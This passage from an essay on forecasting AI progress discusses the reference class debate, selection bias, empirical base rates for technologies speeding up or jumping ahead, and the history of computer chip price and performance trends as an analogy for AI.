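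Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already objected to this way of forecasting AI in an email exchange with Hanson. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that the outside view needs past cases that are close to repeated draws from one distribution. He called anything looser an analogy, and said people tend to choose their analogies after they have decided on the answer. Hanson replied that useful comparisons don't need to meet a condition this strict. For example, one could collect predictions of events that the predictor had called unprecedented, and count how many came true. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson had chosen that class rather than predictions by people whose names end in N, and said Hanson had a good idea of how the count would turn out when he proposed it.

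In 2010, Yudkowsky named the problem "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. One blogger had dismissed self-improving AI by grouping it with prophecies of a new world, none of which, he claimed, had come true. Hanson grouped it with the growth transitions. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which suggest that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look foolish. Whatever happens, one of these classes will seem to have been the obvious choice. Yudkowsky preferred to make weak, vague predictions based on causes.

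Hanson's best reply, made in the comments, was that causal arguments also depend on classifying things. He pointed out that words such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out detail too, and that we can check how well earlier forecasters did when they relied on such words. A reference class also lets critics see its members and name the missing ones. So Yudkowsky's objection is strong against a forecaster who picks one class and treats the question as settled, but much weaker against one who tries several classes and then considers how AI differs.

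Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, later proposed that people stop saying "outside view". He had heard the term applied to reference classes, extended trend lines, averages of several models, deference to experts, and the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. The term got its good reputation from research on reference classes, and he thought the other methods didn't deserve to share it. If forecasters named their method, listeners would know to ask which reference class they had used and why. One commenter replied that people usually make their method clear anyway, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would help enough. Yudkowsky expected people to keep using loose analogies and call them reference class forecasting.

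His own test was whether the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. Solar panels and DNA sequencing have about as little in common with each other as AI has with either, so a count of how often improvement rates rise can reasonably include all three. But neither solar panels nor DNA sequencing could take over the research that improves them, so they are a poor guide to what happens if AI does.

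### How selection goes wrong

If the curriculum expert had remembered only the teams that finished, he would have forecast seven to ten years and missed a 40% chance of no curriculum at all. Histories of technology can mislead in the same way, because people mostly write about what succeeded. In the 1840s the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built a railway in Devon that moved trains using air pressure in a pipe between the rails. The company abandoned the system after about a year, and it is easily left out of an account of how trains got faster. Suppose ten technologies receive heavy investment, and then three speed up, three keep their old pace and four disappear. The true share that sped up is 30%, but a historian who finds only the six survivors will put it at 50%.

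If an analyst chooses the start date after seeing the curve, chance alone can produce an apparent speed-up. Kahneman and Tversky noted that firms with an exceptionally good year tend to do less well the next year, because luck contributed to the first result. Similarly, progress measured from an unusually slow year will usually seem to speed up. Trying many dates increases the risk. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false trend break, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests on neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Epoch's first search for a break in AI progress ran this risk because it tried 5,000 possible dates.

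Railway speed records show what can happen when someone chooses the metric after seeing the result.

| Year | Train | Top speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1829 | *Rocket*, steam, Britain | About 30 |
| 1903 | Electric railcar, Germany | 131 |
| 1938 | *Mallard*, steam, Britain | 126 |
| 2007 | TGV, electric, France | 357 |

For trains of every kind, the speed record rose by 2.0% a year up to 1903 and by 1.0% a year from then to 2007, so the rate of improvement halved. For steam trains alone, the record rose by 1.3% a year up to 1938 and then stopped rising. Following steam up to *Mallard* in 1938 and then switching to the TGV gives 1.3% a year before 1938 and 1.5% after it, so progress appears to accelerate slightly. This last calculation is wrong because an electric train had already gone faster than *Mallard*, but the mistake would be easy to miss on a chart of famous fast trains.

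Even the slowdown of 1903 depends on which dates are chosen. A British steam engine reached about 82 mph in 1854. If that record is included, the top speed rose about 4% a year before 1854 and 1% a year both from 1854 to 1903 and after 1903, so the slowdown begins half a century earlier.

### Six criteria, tried on the railway

These problems suggest six criteria for a reference industry.

1. It has a long record in a stable unit, so that a few unusual years can't pass for a trend. AI itself lacks such a unit, which makes it more important that the comparison has one.
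2. Its speed-up or slowdown has a date, so that researchers can check what changed beforehand.
3. The cause is known from more than the timing, since many things change in any given decade.
4. Data on inputs exist. Without them, nobody can tell whether progress became easier or developers simply paid for more of it.
5. AI shares the mechanism that changed the pace.
6. Whoever selected the industry did so before looking at the outcome.

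The railway does only moderately well.

| Criterion | The railway's record | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Long record, stable unit | Top speed in miles per hour since 1829 | Yes |
| Datable change | A slowdown around the 1850s, based on very few points | Partly |
| Known cause | Track, brakes and heavier trains are all plausible | Partly |
| Data on inputs | Good for money raised to build lines, poor for work on faster engines | Partly |
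| Mechanism AI shares | An investment boom, but also physical limits specific to trains | Partly |
| Selected before seeing the outcome | Anyone choosing it today knows how it turned out | No |

Adding up the marks would be misleading, because the importance of each criterion depends on the question. J. Storrs Hall expected money and talent to speed up AI once it visibly worked. Train speeds rose fastest from 1829 to 1854, a period that included the Railway Mania of the 1840s, when investors put large sums into new lines. This seems to support Hall, but most of that money paid for land, track and stations, and speeds may have risen quickly simply because the steam locomotive was new and had obvious faults to fix. So for testing Hall's argument, the railway's poor data on inputs matter more than its long record of speeds.

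Yudkowsky would probably distrust this exercise. In 2005 he warned that a complicated list of criteria lets people favour their preferred answer at every item, and each "partly" in the table gives them another chance to do so. Researchers can limit the damage by fixing the unit and the criteria before collecting data, and by publishing the industries that failed the criteria along with those that passed. The sixth criterion is the hardest to meet, because the outcomes of famous technologies are common knowledge. Large datasets that other people compiled for other purposes come closest.

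## How often do technologies speed up?

Innovation researchers have compiled cost or performance records for dozens of technologies at a time, mostly without AI in mind. These records are good evidence of how fast technologies improve, but they are less informative about how often the pace rises, because most of the researchers fitted a single constant rate to each technology.

### From electric motors to optical fibre

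Christopher Magee of MIT and his colleagues tracked 28 technologies using 71 measures of performance. They fitted an exponential curve to each record, q = q₀e^(kt), where q is performance, t is time in years and k is the rate. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists the rates, which range from 3.1% for electric motors to 65.1% for sending information through optical fibre. Growth compounds within the year, so for the fastest technologies the yearly gain is much larger than k.

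| Technology | k | Gain in a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 3% | 22 |
| Batteries | 7.0% | 7% | 9.9 |
| Solar panels | 9.5% | 10% | 7.3 |
| Aircraft | 12.2% | 13% | 5.7 |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 34% | 2.4 |
| Computer processors | 36.3% | 44% | 1.9 |
| Wireless transmission | 50.4% | 66% | 1.4 |
| Optical transmission | 65.1% | 92% | 1.1 |

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, propose an explanation for both the exponential growth and the large differences. Inventors mostly combine existing ideas, and each new idea can be combined with others, so the stock of ideas grows in proportion to its size. How much a product benefits from this growth depends partly on how strongly its parts affect one another. An engineer who changes one part of an engine often has to redesign several others,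 which slows improvement.

Measurements like Magee's cover less than 15% of US patents, and almost nobody has made them for software. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to fill this gap by estimating improvement rates from the patents themselves. They started with 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015, which examiners had classified under both an American and an international system. They treated the overlap between an American class and an international class as one technology if it contained at least 100 patents and more than chance would produce. This gave them 1,757 technologies containing 97% of the patents.

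They then measured how central each patent was in the network of citations, meaning how often it lay on a chain of citations connecting other patents. They scaled the result from 0 to 1, so that patents of different ages and fields could be compared. For 30 technologies with measured rates, they fitted a formula linking the average centrality X to k:

k = e^(6.217X − 4.974)

An average centrality of 0.5 implies a rate of about 15%, and 0.6 implies about 29%, before a correction for working in logarithms. Singh and colleagues applied the formula to all 1,757 technologies.

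Most of the technologies improved slowly. The average rate was 19%, but more than 60% of them were below 12.5%, with candles at 2.8% and hammocks at 3.4%. Only 201 improved faster than computer chips, and the fastest twenty all involved software. Network management, the fastest, had an estimated k of 228.8%, which would mean that its performance rises almost tenfold every year.

That last figure is hard to believe. The fastest technology in Magee's list had a rate of 65%, so the formula is being used far outside the range where anyone has checked it. Patents can also stop tracking performance when companies change how they use them. Barry and colleagues found that corn yields rose by 1.2 to 2.4% a year, and that a similar patent model gave a matching 1.5% when they used patents filed before 2008. The model's results no longer matched after patenting practices began to change that year. Software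 is probably among the fastest technologies, so rapid progress in AI is less surprising than it would be in engines. But Singh and colleagues produced only one rate per technology, which can't show whether progress sped up.

### Are the curves really S-shaped?

Some readers of these charts object that many of the lines look S-shaped. On a logarithmic chart, an S would mean that the improvement rate rises and later falls. If these readers are right, the apparent constant rate comes from fitting a straight line to a curve, and nearly every technology would speed up at some point.

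Part of the disagreement comes from confusing adoption with performance. Adoption has to level off because it can't exceed 100%. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, suggest that a smooth performance curve can produce an S-shaped adoption curve because customers start switching in large numbers when the new technology becomes about as good as the old one. They tested this by comparing the cost of sending music and video over the internet with the cost of sending CDs and DVDs by post, and the timing roughly fitted. Users who first notice a technology when it catches up with the old one will think it arrived suddenly, even if it had been improving steadily.

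Performance curves sometimes flatten, but Singh and colleagues argue that this tends to happen to a single component or company, not to the technology as a whole. They cite one study in which the flattening was specific to individual firms, and another, on the use of light to print circuits on chips, in which the apparent limit didn't last.

Suppose each generation of a device improves by 10% a year for three years, 54% a year for the next four, and 10% a year for the last three, before another generation replaces it. Performance rises about tenfold each decade, or 26% a year, and a fifty-year chart on a log scale is nearly straight. Someone who has only the first seven years of a generation will see the rate jump from 10% to 54% and may conclude that progress has accelerated. Both descriptions are accurate for the period they cover. AI's reasoning models could be the fast part of such a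 generation, and two years of data can't rule that out.

### Six measures that did accelerate

Over longer periods, even the steady trend may speed up. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six data series covering storage, transmission and calculation, each in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The storage data begin with punch cards, and the calculation data with mechanical calculators. To avoid following every product, the researchers used only the points that set a new record.

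They fitted a family of curves that includes the ordinary exponential as a special case:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, α and β set the level and the slope, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until performance becomes infinite on a particular date. For all six measures, λ was negative and statistically significant, so the improvement rate had risen.

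The infinite date is impossible, and Nagy and colleagues put little weight on it. Two exponentials joined at a break also fitted better than a single one in all six cases. By a criterion that penalises extra parameters, the joined exponentials did slightly better than the smooth curve in five of the six, but the differences were too small to choose between them. Epoch had the same difficulty with AI. Even a century of data may show that a technology sped up but not whether it did so gradually or all at once.

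Six out of six is a striking result, but it comes from a narrow class of measures. All six concern information, the later ones share the same electronics, and computing was already known to have done unusually well. The researchers also warned that a curve fitted to the past may predict badly. *Trends in Computing* (Blok, 2011) tracked the prices of computer parts, and when Blok extended the figures to 2021, they showed a dramatic slowdown.

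### How well old trends predict

A better test of whether rates stay constant is to make forecasts from old data and check them against later data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six proposed laws this way on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A generalised version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as good. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also gives Wright's law only a slight advantage. The two laws make the same predictions when total production grows exponentially, which it roughly did for most of these technologies. If production suddenly grows faster, only Wright's law predicts faster progress.

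Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors in such forecasts should be. They treated progress as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock whose typical size is K, the technology's volatility. In a random walk, each year's progress starts from wherever the previous year ended, so the gain from a lucky year is permanent and the shocks add up, whereas costs that follow an ordinary trend line return to it after a lucky year.

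A forecaster who has m years of changes estimates μ by their average, and then extends it t years ahead. Two things go wrong. The future brings t new shocks, which contribute K²t to the expected squared error. The estimate of μ is also off, with an expected squared error of K²/m, and since the forecaster applies it for t years, this contributes K²t²/m. Together they give

expected squared error = K²(t + t²/m)

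Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. From every possible date in the past, they used the six most recent years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. This seems to be because good years tend to follow good years. To match the errors, the researchers had to assume a correlation of about 0.45 between neighbouring years. Short runs of fast progress are therefore common even when the underlying rate hasn't changed.

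Farmer and Lafond also tried longer histories, of up to 16 yearly changes, and the forecasts improved by roughly as much as expected if rates were constant. If lasting changes of pace were common, the older data should have been misleading. They saw clear trend breaks in some series but concluded that breaks were neither large enough nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. They didn't count the breaks, so their work supports a low base rate without giving a number.

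That conclusion applies best to technologies like the 53 they studied, of which 39 are chemicals, plastics or metals. The chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so any later change is missing. Only four of the technologies are computer or electronic hardware, and none is software. The researchers also dropped 13 others, including nuclear power, because their costs showed no clear improvement.

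The evidence is mixed on whether forecasts tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts were somewhat too optimistic at horizons beyond eleven years, which would happen if some technologies were levelling off. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods, describes a later test on six energy technologies in which every method, including asking experts, predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

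### What a short record can show

We can use the formula to estimate how large a speed-up has to be before it stands out. Suppose a technology improves by 10% a year with a volatility of 0.15, which is about right for solar panels. With ten years of data and a forecast five years ahead, the expected squared error is 0.15² × (5 + 25/10), or about 0.17. Its square root is 0.41 in log units, so a typical miss is a factor of about 1.5.

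If the rate rises from 10% to 18% a year and stays there, after five years the technology will be 1.42 times as good as forecast, a difference of 0.35 log units. Although the improvement rate has nearly doubled, the result is within one standard error of the forecast. Allowing for the correlation between neighbouring years, and for the forecaster also having to estimate K, raises the standard error to about 0.6.

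The rate would have to rise to about 30% by the simple formula, or 40% by the fuller one, for the difference to reach two standard errors. In this example, five years is barely long enough to detect the threefold rise that METR called rapid acceleration in its survey.

Testing more models over the same period would add little evidence about the pace of progress. In a random walk, the best estimate of the drift is the total change divided by the number of years, so only the first and last points matter. Twenty models released over three years give a better estimate of the volatility than three models would, but they still cover only three years. Epoch's first analysis treated AI scores as scatter around a line. If lucky breakthroughs instead raise all later scores, a few of them close together will look like a trend break, and the analysis will overstate how certain the break is. Epoch's later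 test, which judged each curve by its predictions, is less exposed to this problem.

AI's time horizons can serve as a rough example. They grew threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year for the next two years, which put them 2.4 natural log units above the old trend. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also fluctuate more, with K, their measure of fluctuation, equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. For a technology growing threefold a year, this implies a K of about 0.86. With five years of earlier data, the speed-up is between 1.4 and 1.7 standard errors, depending on whether fluctuations in neighbouring years are correlated. A technology whose underlying growth rate hadn't changed would speed up at least this much by chance perhaps 5 to 8% of the time.

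This probably understates the evidence, because the relation between speed and volatility comes from data on production costs, and AI may progress more smoothly than its speed suggests. But people chose 2024 as the date to test after seeing the data, which weakens the evidence. The speed-up is more likely real than not, but a forecaster who started out thinking that lasting speed-ups are rare has reason to remain uncertain.

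### Sudden jumps

A technology can also jump ahead and then continue at its old pace. AI Impacts looked for such jumps because a sudden advance in AI might leave little time to prepare for it. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions, many from friends and from questions posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They then studied 37 technological trends.

The size of each jump is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain. Seventeen trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 13 of those, roughly a third of all the trends studied, had one of more than a hundred. Grace (2020) judged that some of these jumps held up under any plausible reading of the earlier trend. They include an Egyptian pyramid of about 2650 BC and the first transatlantic telegraph, which in 1858 replaced ships as the fastest way to send a short message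 across the ocean.

The list also includes the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was launched in the same year and, at 211 metres, was almost twice as long as any earlier ship. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* puts the jump at around 400 years of progress at the previous rate, but the researchers had no long record of the world's largest ships, so they used British warships for comparison. *Discontinuous Progress*, a separate investigation, puts the same jump at about 40 years.

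Whether a large new warship counts as a jump or as part of a continuing acceleration also depends on the curve the researcher expected. The record of warship tonnage contains eleven jumps of more than ten years if the expected growth is exponential, but none if it follows a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising.

A third is certainly too high as a base rate for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* says the researchers mostly studied cases that already looked likely to contain jumps. Some turned out to be smooth. Penicillin, for example, caused no jump of more than ten years' progress in the trend in American syphilis deaths. Grace also warns that much of the data is unreliable and that the method involves many judgement calls, though she expects the broad picture to hold.

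Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them look biggest where progress was slowest. A doubling equals 70 years of progress in a trend that grows by 1% a year, but less than two years for computer processors. A hundred-year jump in processors would multiply their performance several million billion times. AI has been improving too quickly for its jumps to equal many years of progress. The jump that came with reasoning models equaled about nine months of earlier progress on Epoch's index, so AI Impacts' method would not have counted it.

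## What do computer chips show?

Computer chips are the usual example of steady exponential progress, but economists also measured an acceleration in the industry. They disagreed about its cause, then argued for more than a decade over how much of it had gone away.

### Moore's law

Moore's law concerns the number of components, mostly tiny switches called transistors, on a leading chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that this number had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, according to *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017), though *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives his revised figure as 18 months. The number of components grows by 100% a year if it doubles every year, 59% if it doubles every 18 months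 and 41% if it doubles every two years. Over ten years, the original pace would multiply the number by roughly 1,000, compared with 100 for the 18-month doubling time and 32 for the two-year one.

Moore's law doesn't cover speed or price. A chip with twice as many transistors may be less than twice as fast, and it may cost more, so the trends in transistor count, speed and price can each accelerate or slow independently.

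### The cost of a calculation since 1850

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated the cost of computation from 1850 to 2006, using data on 253 devices. He assigned a speed of 1 to a person who, working by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He measured early machines mostly by how long they took to add, later ones by formulas combining several features, and still later ones by benchmark tests. The cost of a fixed amount of computation fell about seven-trillion-fold over the whole period.

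He fitted connected straight lines to the logarithm of the cost, with a joint every ten years from 1945. The table converts his results into improvement rates for computing power per dollar.

| Period | Improvement rate | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Under 1% | Over 100 |
| 1945–55 | 57% | 1.5 |
| 1955–65 | 53% | 1.6 |
| 1965–75 | 44% | 1.9 |
| 1975–85 | 24% | 3.2 |
| 1985–95 | 110% | 0.9 |
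| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 |

A separate test put the main break at 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. Electronic machines were replacing mechanical calculators at the time, so the cause is unusually clear. But Nordhaus also switched to a different measure of performance around then, which could have created a false break.

Two checks make that unlikely. Between 1900 and 1978, addition speed alone rose at nearly the same rate as his full index. A colleague also had a Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test, and 410 billion times as fast by the index, which linked several different tests. AI researchers can't easily repeat this check, because new models soon get near-perfect scores on old benchmarks.

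The second clear speed-up, in 1985, followed the slowest decade since the war, which Nordhaus couldn't explain. Counted in doublings per year, progress in 1985–95 was 3.4 times as fast as in the previous decade, but only 1.8 times as fast as the average for 1945–75. AI's speed-up in 2024 also followed an unusually slow period, a single year in this case, so its size also depends on which earlier period it is compared with.

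Errors in the level of such a series often do little harm. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the vertical axis of a chart in an earlier version of Nordhaus's work seems to be off by a factor of about ten million. That error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

Errors in the slope are harder to notice. Nordhaus compared two popular benchmarks on the same 30 computers, released over eleven months. The scores had a correlation of 0.96, so the benchmarks ranked the machines similarly. Yet performance per dollar improved by 46% a year on one and 27% on the other, and the publishers couldn't explain the difference. Similar rankings across AI benchmarks are likewise poor evidence that the benchmarks measure the pace of progress correctly.

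### How to price a better chip

A quality-adjusted price index tracks the cost of a fixed amount of performance, even as the products on sale change. Suppose chip A costs $200 in the first year and scores 100 on a performance test. In the second year, the maker launches chip B, which also costs $200 but scores 150. Each point of performance cost $2.00 in the first year and costs $1.33 in the second, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by a third and performance per dollar has risen by 50%. In general, if the quality-adjusted price falls by a fraction p, performance per dollar rises by 1/(1 − p) − 1.

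One common method is the matched-model index, which compares only products on sale in both years. In this example, that means chip A. If the maker cuts A's price to $133 to compete with B, the index correctly falls by a third. If A stays at $200, the index doesn't move, although buyers can now get 50% more for their money.

A hedonic index instead uses a regression to separate changes in price from changes in quality:

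ln P = a + b ln S + δD + e

Here P is a chip's price, S is its score, D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second, and e is an error term. The coefficient b measures how price rises with performance, and δ is the change in the logarithm of price at a fixed level of performance. If b is 1, comparing A in the first year with B in the second gives δ = −ln 1.5, or −0.405, which is again a one-third fall in price.

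Old chips can distort this index too. If A stays at $200 in the second year and the regression gives it as much weight as B, δ is only about −0.20, a fall of 18%. That understates the fall in prices if hardly anyone still buys A. Without sales figures, an economist has to decide how long a chip's list price remains informative.

### The speed-up of the 1990s

Quality-adjusted prices of microprocessors, the general-purpose chips that run a computer's programs, fell by 30% a year from 1988 to 1994 and by 63% a year from 1994 to 2001. Annual growth in quality per dollar therefore rose from 43% to 170%, and the doubling time dropped from nearly two years to about eight months. Measured in doublings per year, progress became 2.8 times as fast, close to the threefold increase that METR called rapid acceleration.

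The change in microprocessor prices was too large to dismiss as noise. Tests that allow prices to follow a random walk detect breaks in 1994 and 2001. The evidence is weaker for memory chips, whose prices swing with gluts and shortages. For chips as a whole, the same tests give only weak evidence of a single break, in 1995.

Jorgenson (2001) attributed the faster fall in prices to competition, which had shortened the time between generations of chips from three years to two in 1995. He warned that the acceleration might be temporary. A new generation usually makes the smallest features on a chip 30% narrower, so about twice as many fit in the same area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). According to an industry account in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), generations had lasted three years since the 1960s. For example, the smallest features shrank from 500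 to 350 nanometres in the generation from 1992 to 1995.

Byrne and colleagues put Intel's average cycle at 2.9 years from 1971 to 1994 and 1.9 years from 1994 to 2014. This means transistor density grew about 27% a year in the first period and 44% a year in the second, or 1.5 times as many doublings a year. The acceleration was real and lasting, but much smaller than the change in prices.

Changing profit margins help explain the gap. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make and sells for $200. If competition forces the price down to $150, the price falls 25% without any technical progress. In *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, Aizcorbe (2002) examined data on Intel's operations and found that its markups on microprocessors had shrunk substantially.

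Memory chip prices fell faster after 1995 mainly because of a reversal in margins. At Micron, the largest American producer, the ratio of price to cost rose in the early 1990s and then fell. Micron's cost per transistor also began to fall nearly twice as fast.

The role of margins in microprocessor prices is less clear. Intel's company-wide accounts show a fairly stable markup in the late 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with Aizcorbe's finding, though her figures cover only the microprocessor business. Changes in the price per transistor explain only about a quarter of the acceleration in microprocessor prices. Much of the rest probably came from better chip designs and from buyers who were willing to pay more for speed as the internet spread.

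The technical speed-up is also hard to date. The arrival dates of new manufacturing processes suggest it began in 1993 or 1994. In 2005, however, the industry's planners changed their date for the shorter cycle from the mid-1990s to 1998. That would put the shorter cycle about three years after the price break that Jorgenson had attributed to it.

Nordhaus's series doesn't show this acceleration. The rate of improvement he measured is slightly lower after 1995 than in the decade before, though the difference is within the margin of error. He measured the cost of whole computers, and the chip is only part of that cost. In late 2005, for example, a $218 Intel processor went into a Dell computer that sold for $809.

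### How much of the later slowdown was real?

After 2001, microprocessor prices fell more slowly, by about 40% a year. Intel's manufacturing kept improving at the same pace. The company kept to its two-year cycle, and its production cost per transistor on leading chips fell steadily by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. Its profit margins had dropped when the technology boom ended, and their recovery slowed the fall in prices.

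The official figures soon showed a much bigger slowdown. In the US Producer Price Index, microprocessor prices fell by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, 26% a year from 2004 to 2009 and only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. If those figures are accurate, performance per dollar went from nearly doubling every year to rising by about 6% a year.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) suggested that the official index might be substantially understating the fall in prices, and they set out the argument in detail in 2017. They could reproduce the official trend with a matched-model index of Intel's list prices, which had begun to stay fixed after launch, like chip A's when it stays at $200. Intel cut the price within a year of launch for every desktop chip from 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those launched from 2004 to 2009, and about 20% of those launched from 2010 to 2012. Perhaps Intel had stopped reducing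 prices, or perhaps it gave large customers private discounts. Outsiders can't tell, because Intel doesn't release what buyers paid for each chip.

Byrne and colleagues built a hedonic index that used only the prices from each chip's first year on sale. They measured quality with tests from SPEC, a non-profit that sets performance benchmarks. Their index fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, which means performance per dollar improved by 72% a year, compared with 6% in the official index. Buyers in 2013 got nearly nine times as much performance per dollar as in 2009 according to the hedonic index, but only 28% more according to the official one.

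A rough check supports the direction of this result. List prices of newly launched chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and benchmark performance rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Dividing 1.29 by 0.89 gives 1.45, so a dollar bought about 45% more performance each year. That is well below 72% but much further from 6%.

Another economist, Kenneth Flamm, doubted that hidden discounts were the explanation. He found that Intel's list prices had kept their usual relationship to prices on a retail website. Byrne and colleagues replied that large buyers might get discounts that small buyers never see. They also tried adjusting prices for technical features such as clock speed instead of for performance, as Flamm had done. The resulting price index fell much more slowly after 2004, much like the official one. They think this method missed real progress because Intel had found other ways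 to raise performance.

Clock speed itself, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, had hit a physical limit. Until about 2004, chipmakers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power use, a relationship known as Dennard scaling. When this ended, faster clocks produced more heat than a chip could shed. Intel began putting several processing units, or cores, on each chip, which helps most when a computer can split up the work. Performance on SPEC's tests had risen by 60% a year in the 1990s and 41% a year from 2000 to 2004, so the later rate of 29% was a real slowdown.

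*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended the record to 2022. SPEC has separate tests for integer (whole-number) and floating-point arithmetic, and for doing one task quickly versus many tasks at once. The paper gives its rates as base-10 logarithms, which the table converts into yearly improvement in performance per dollar.

| SPEC test | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
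|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, many tasks | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Integer, one task | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| Floating-point, many tasks | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Floating-point, one task | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Average | 57% | 23% | 3% |

In their summary, Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s and "not earlier", but in their results the average rate more than halves after 2005. Their figure of 23% for 2005–15 is far below the 72% that Byrne and colleagues found for 2009–13, though both groups used SPEC scores. The difference may come from the methods, the dates or the choice of chips. Coyle and Hampton's sample leans towards powerful servers, while Byrne and colleagues' covers Intel's desktop chips. The size of the slowdown is therefore still uncertain.

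The 1990s boom may also have been smaller than it looked. Coyle and Hampton cite a 2023 index by Byrne and other colleagues, based on transistor counts, that shows a milder boom and a milder slowdown from the late 2000s than the official figures do.

### Graphics and AI chips

Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), or on similar chips that do many simple calculations at once. Using data on 470 chips, Coyle and Hampton estimated that GPU performance per dollar rose by 39% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 21% a year from 2015 to 2022. A single exponential fitted to the same data gives 33% a year for the whole period. The slowdown in 2015 is statistically significant, but individual chips are scattered widely around the fitted line, and the researchers chose 2015 mainly so that the points where the line can change slope would be evenly spaced.

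They also had to guess how much computing had moved from ordinary processors to GPUs. If GPUs had a 5% share by 2022, computing per dollar improved by about 4% a year from 2015. If their share was 50%, it improved by about 21% a year. Switching from one kind of chip to another can therefore matter more than progress in either kind.

Grace (2017) had tried to measure the slowdown while it was happening. Computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but her two best sources suggested that this now took about twelve, a drop in the annual improvement rate from 78% to 21%. She called the finding tentative because her sources conflicted. Errors that hardly matter on a chart covering a trillionfold improvement can easily hide a change over a few years.

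Epoch AI estimated how much performance buyers got for an average dollar spent on chips designed or bought for AI in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Across 24 types of chip, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier.

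A longer comparison suggests that the jump in 2024 was one generation of chips replacing another within a fairly steady trend, rather than the dramatic acceleration these three years of data could imply on their own. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. Over nine years, that is also about 49% a year, though two chips can't establish a trend.

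A matched-model index would have missed most of this progress. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip before Blackwell, at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. A buyer who stayed with the H100 therefore got about 15% more performance per dollar in 2025, before inflation, while the average dollar spent on AI chips bought more than twice as much performance as in 2023.

Profit margins also affect these figures. Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. One of Google's chips appears to give over three times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB200, but an unknown part of that gap comes from this difference in how the chips are valued. A shift in spending towards Google's chips would therefore look like technical progress even if neither company's chips had improved.

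Measured progress also depends on the format of the numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses calculations with 32-bit numbers, although AI training usually uses shorter, less precise numbers that chips can process faster. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so doubling the speed by halving the bits doesn't count as an improvement, even though it is one for an AI developer whose model works equally well with shorter numbers.

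### One industry, several answers

In 2004, transistor density was rising steadily, benchmark performance more slowly, and clock speed hardly at all. In the mid-1990s, density had started rising faster and chip prices falling faster, but computing per dollar, as Nordhaus measured it, had not started improving faster. A price war between AI companies could likewise make a fixed level of capability cheaper without the best models improving any faster.

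Economists could make partial sense of the chip record because they had evidence from inside the factories. The width of the smallest feature on a chip depends on neither profit margins nor the choice of benchmark, and Intel's production costs showed changes in manufacturing separately from the company's pricing decisions. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the amount developers spend to reach a fixed level of performance, which outsiders mostly can't see.

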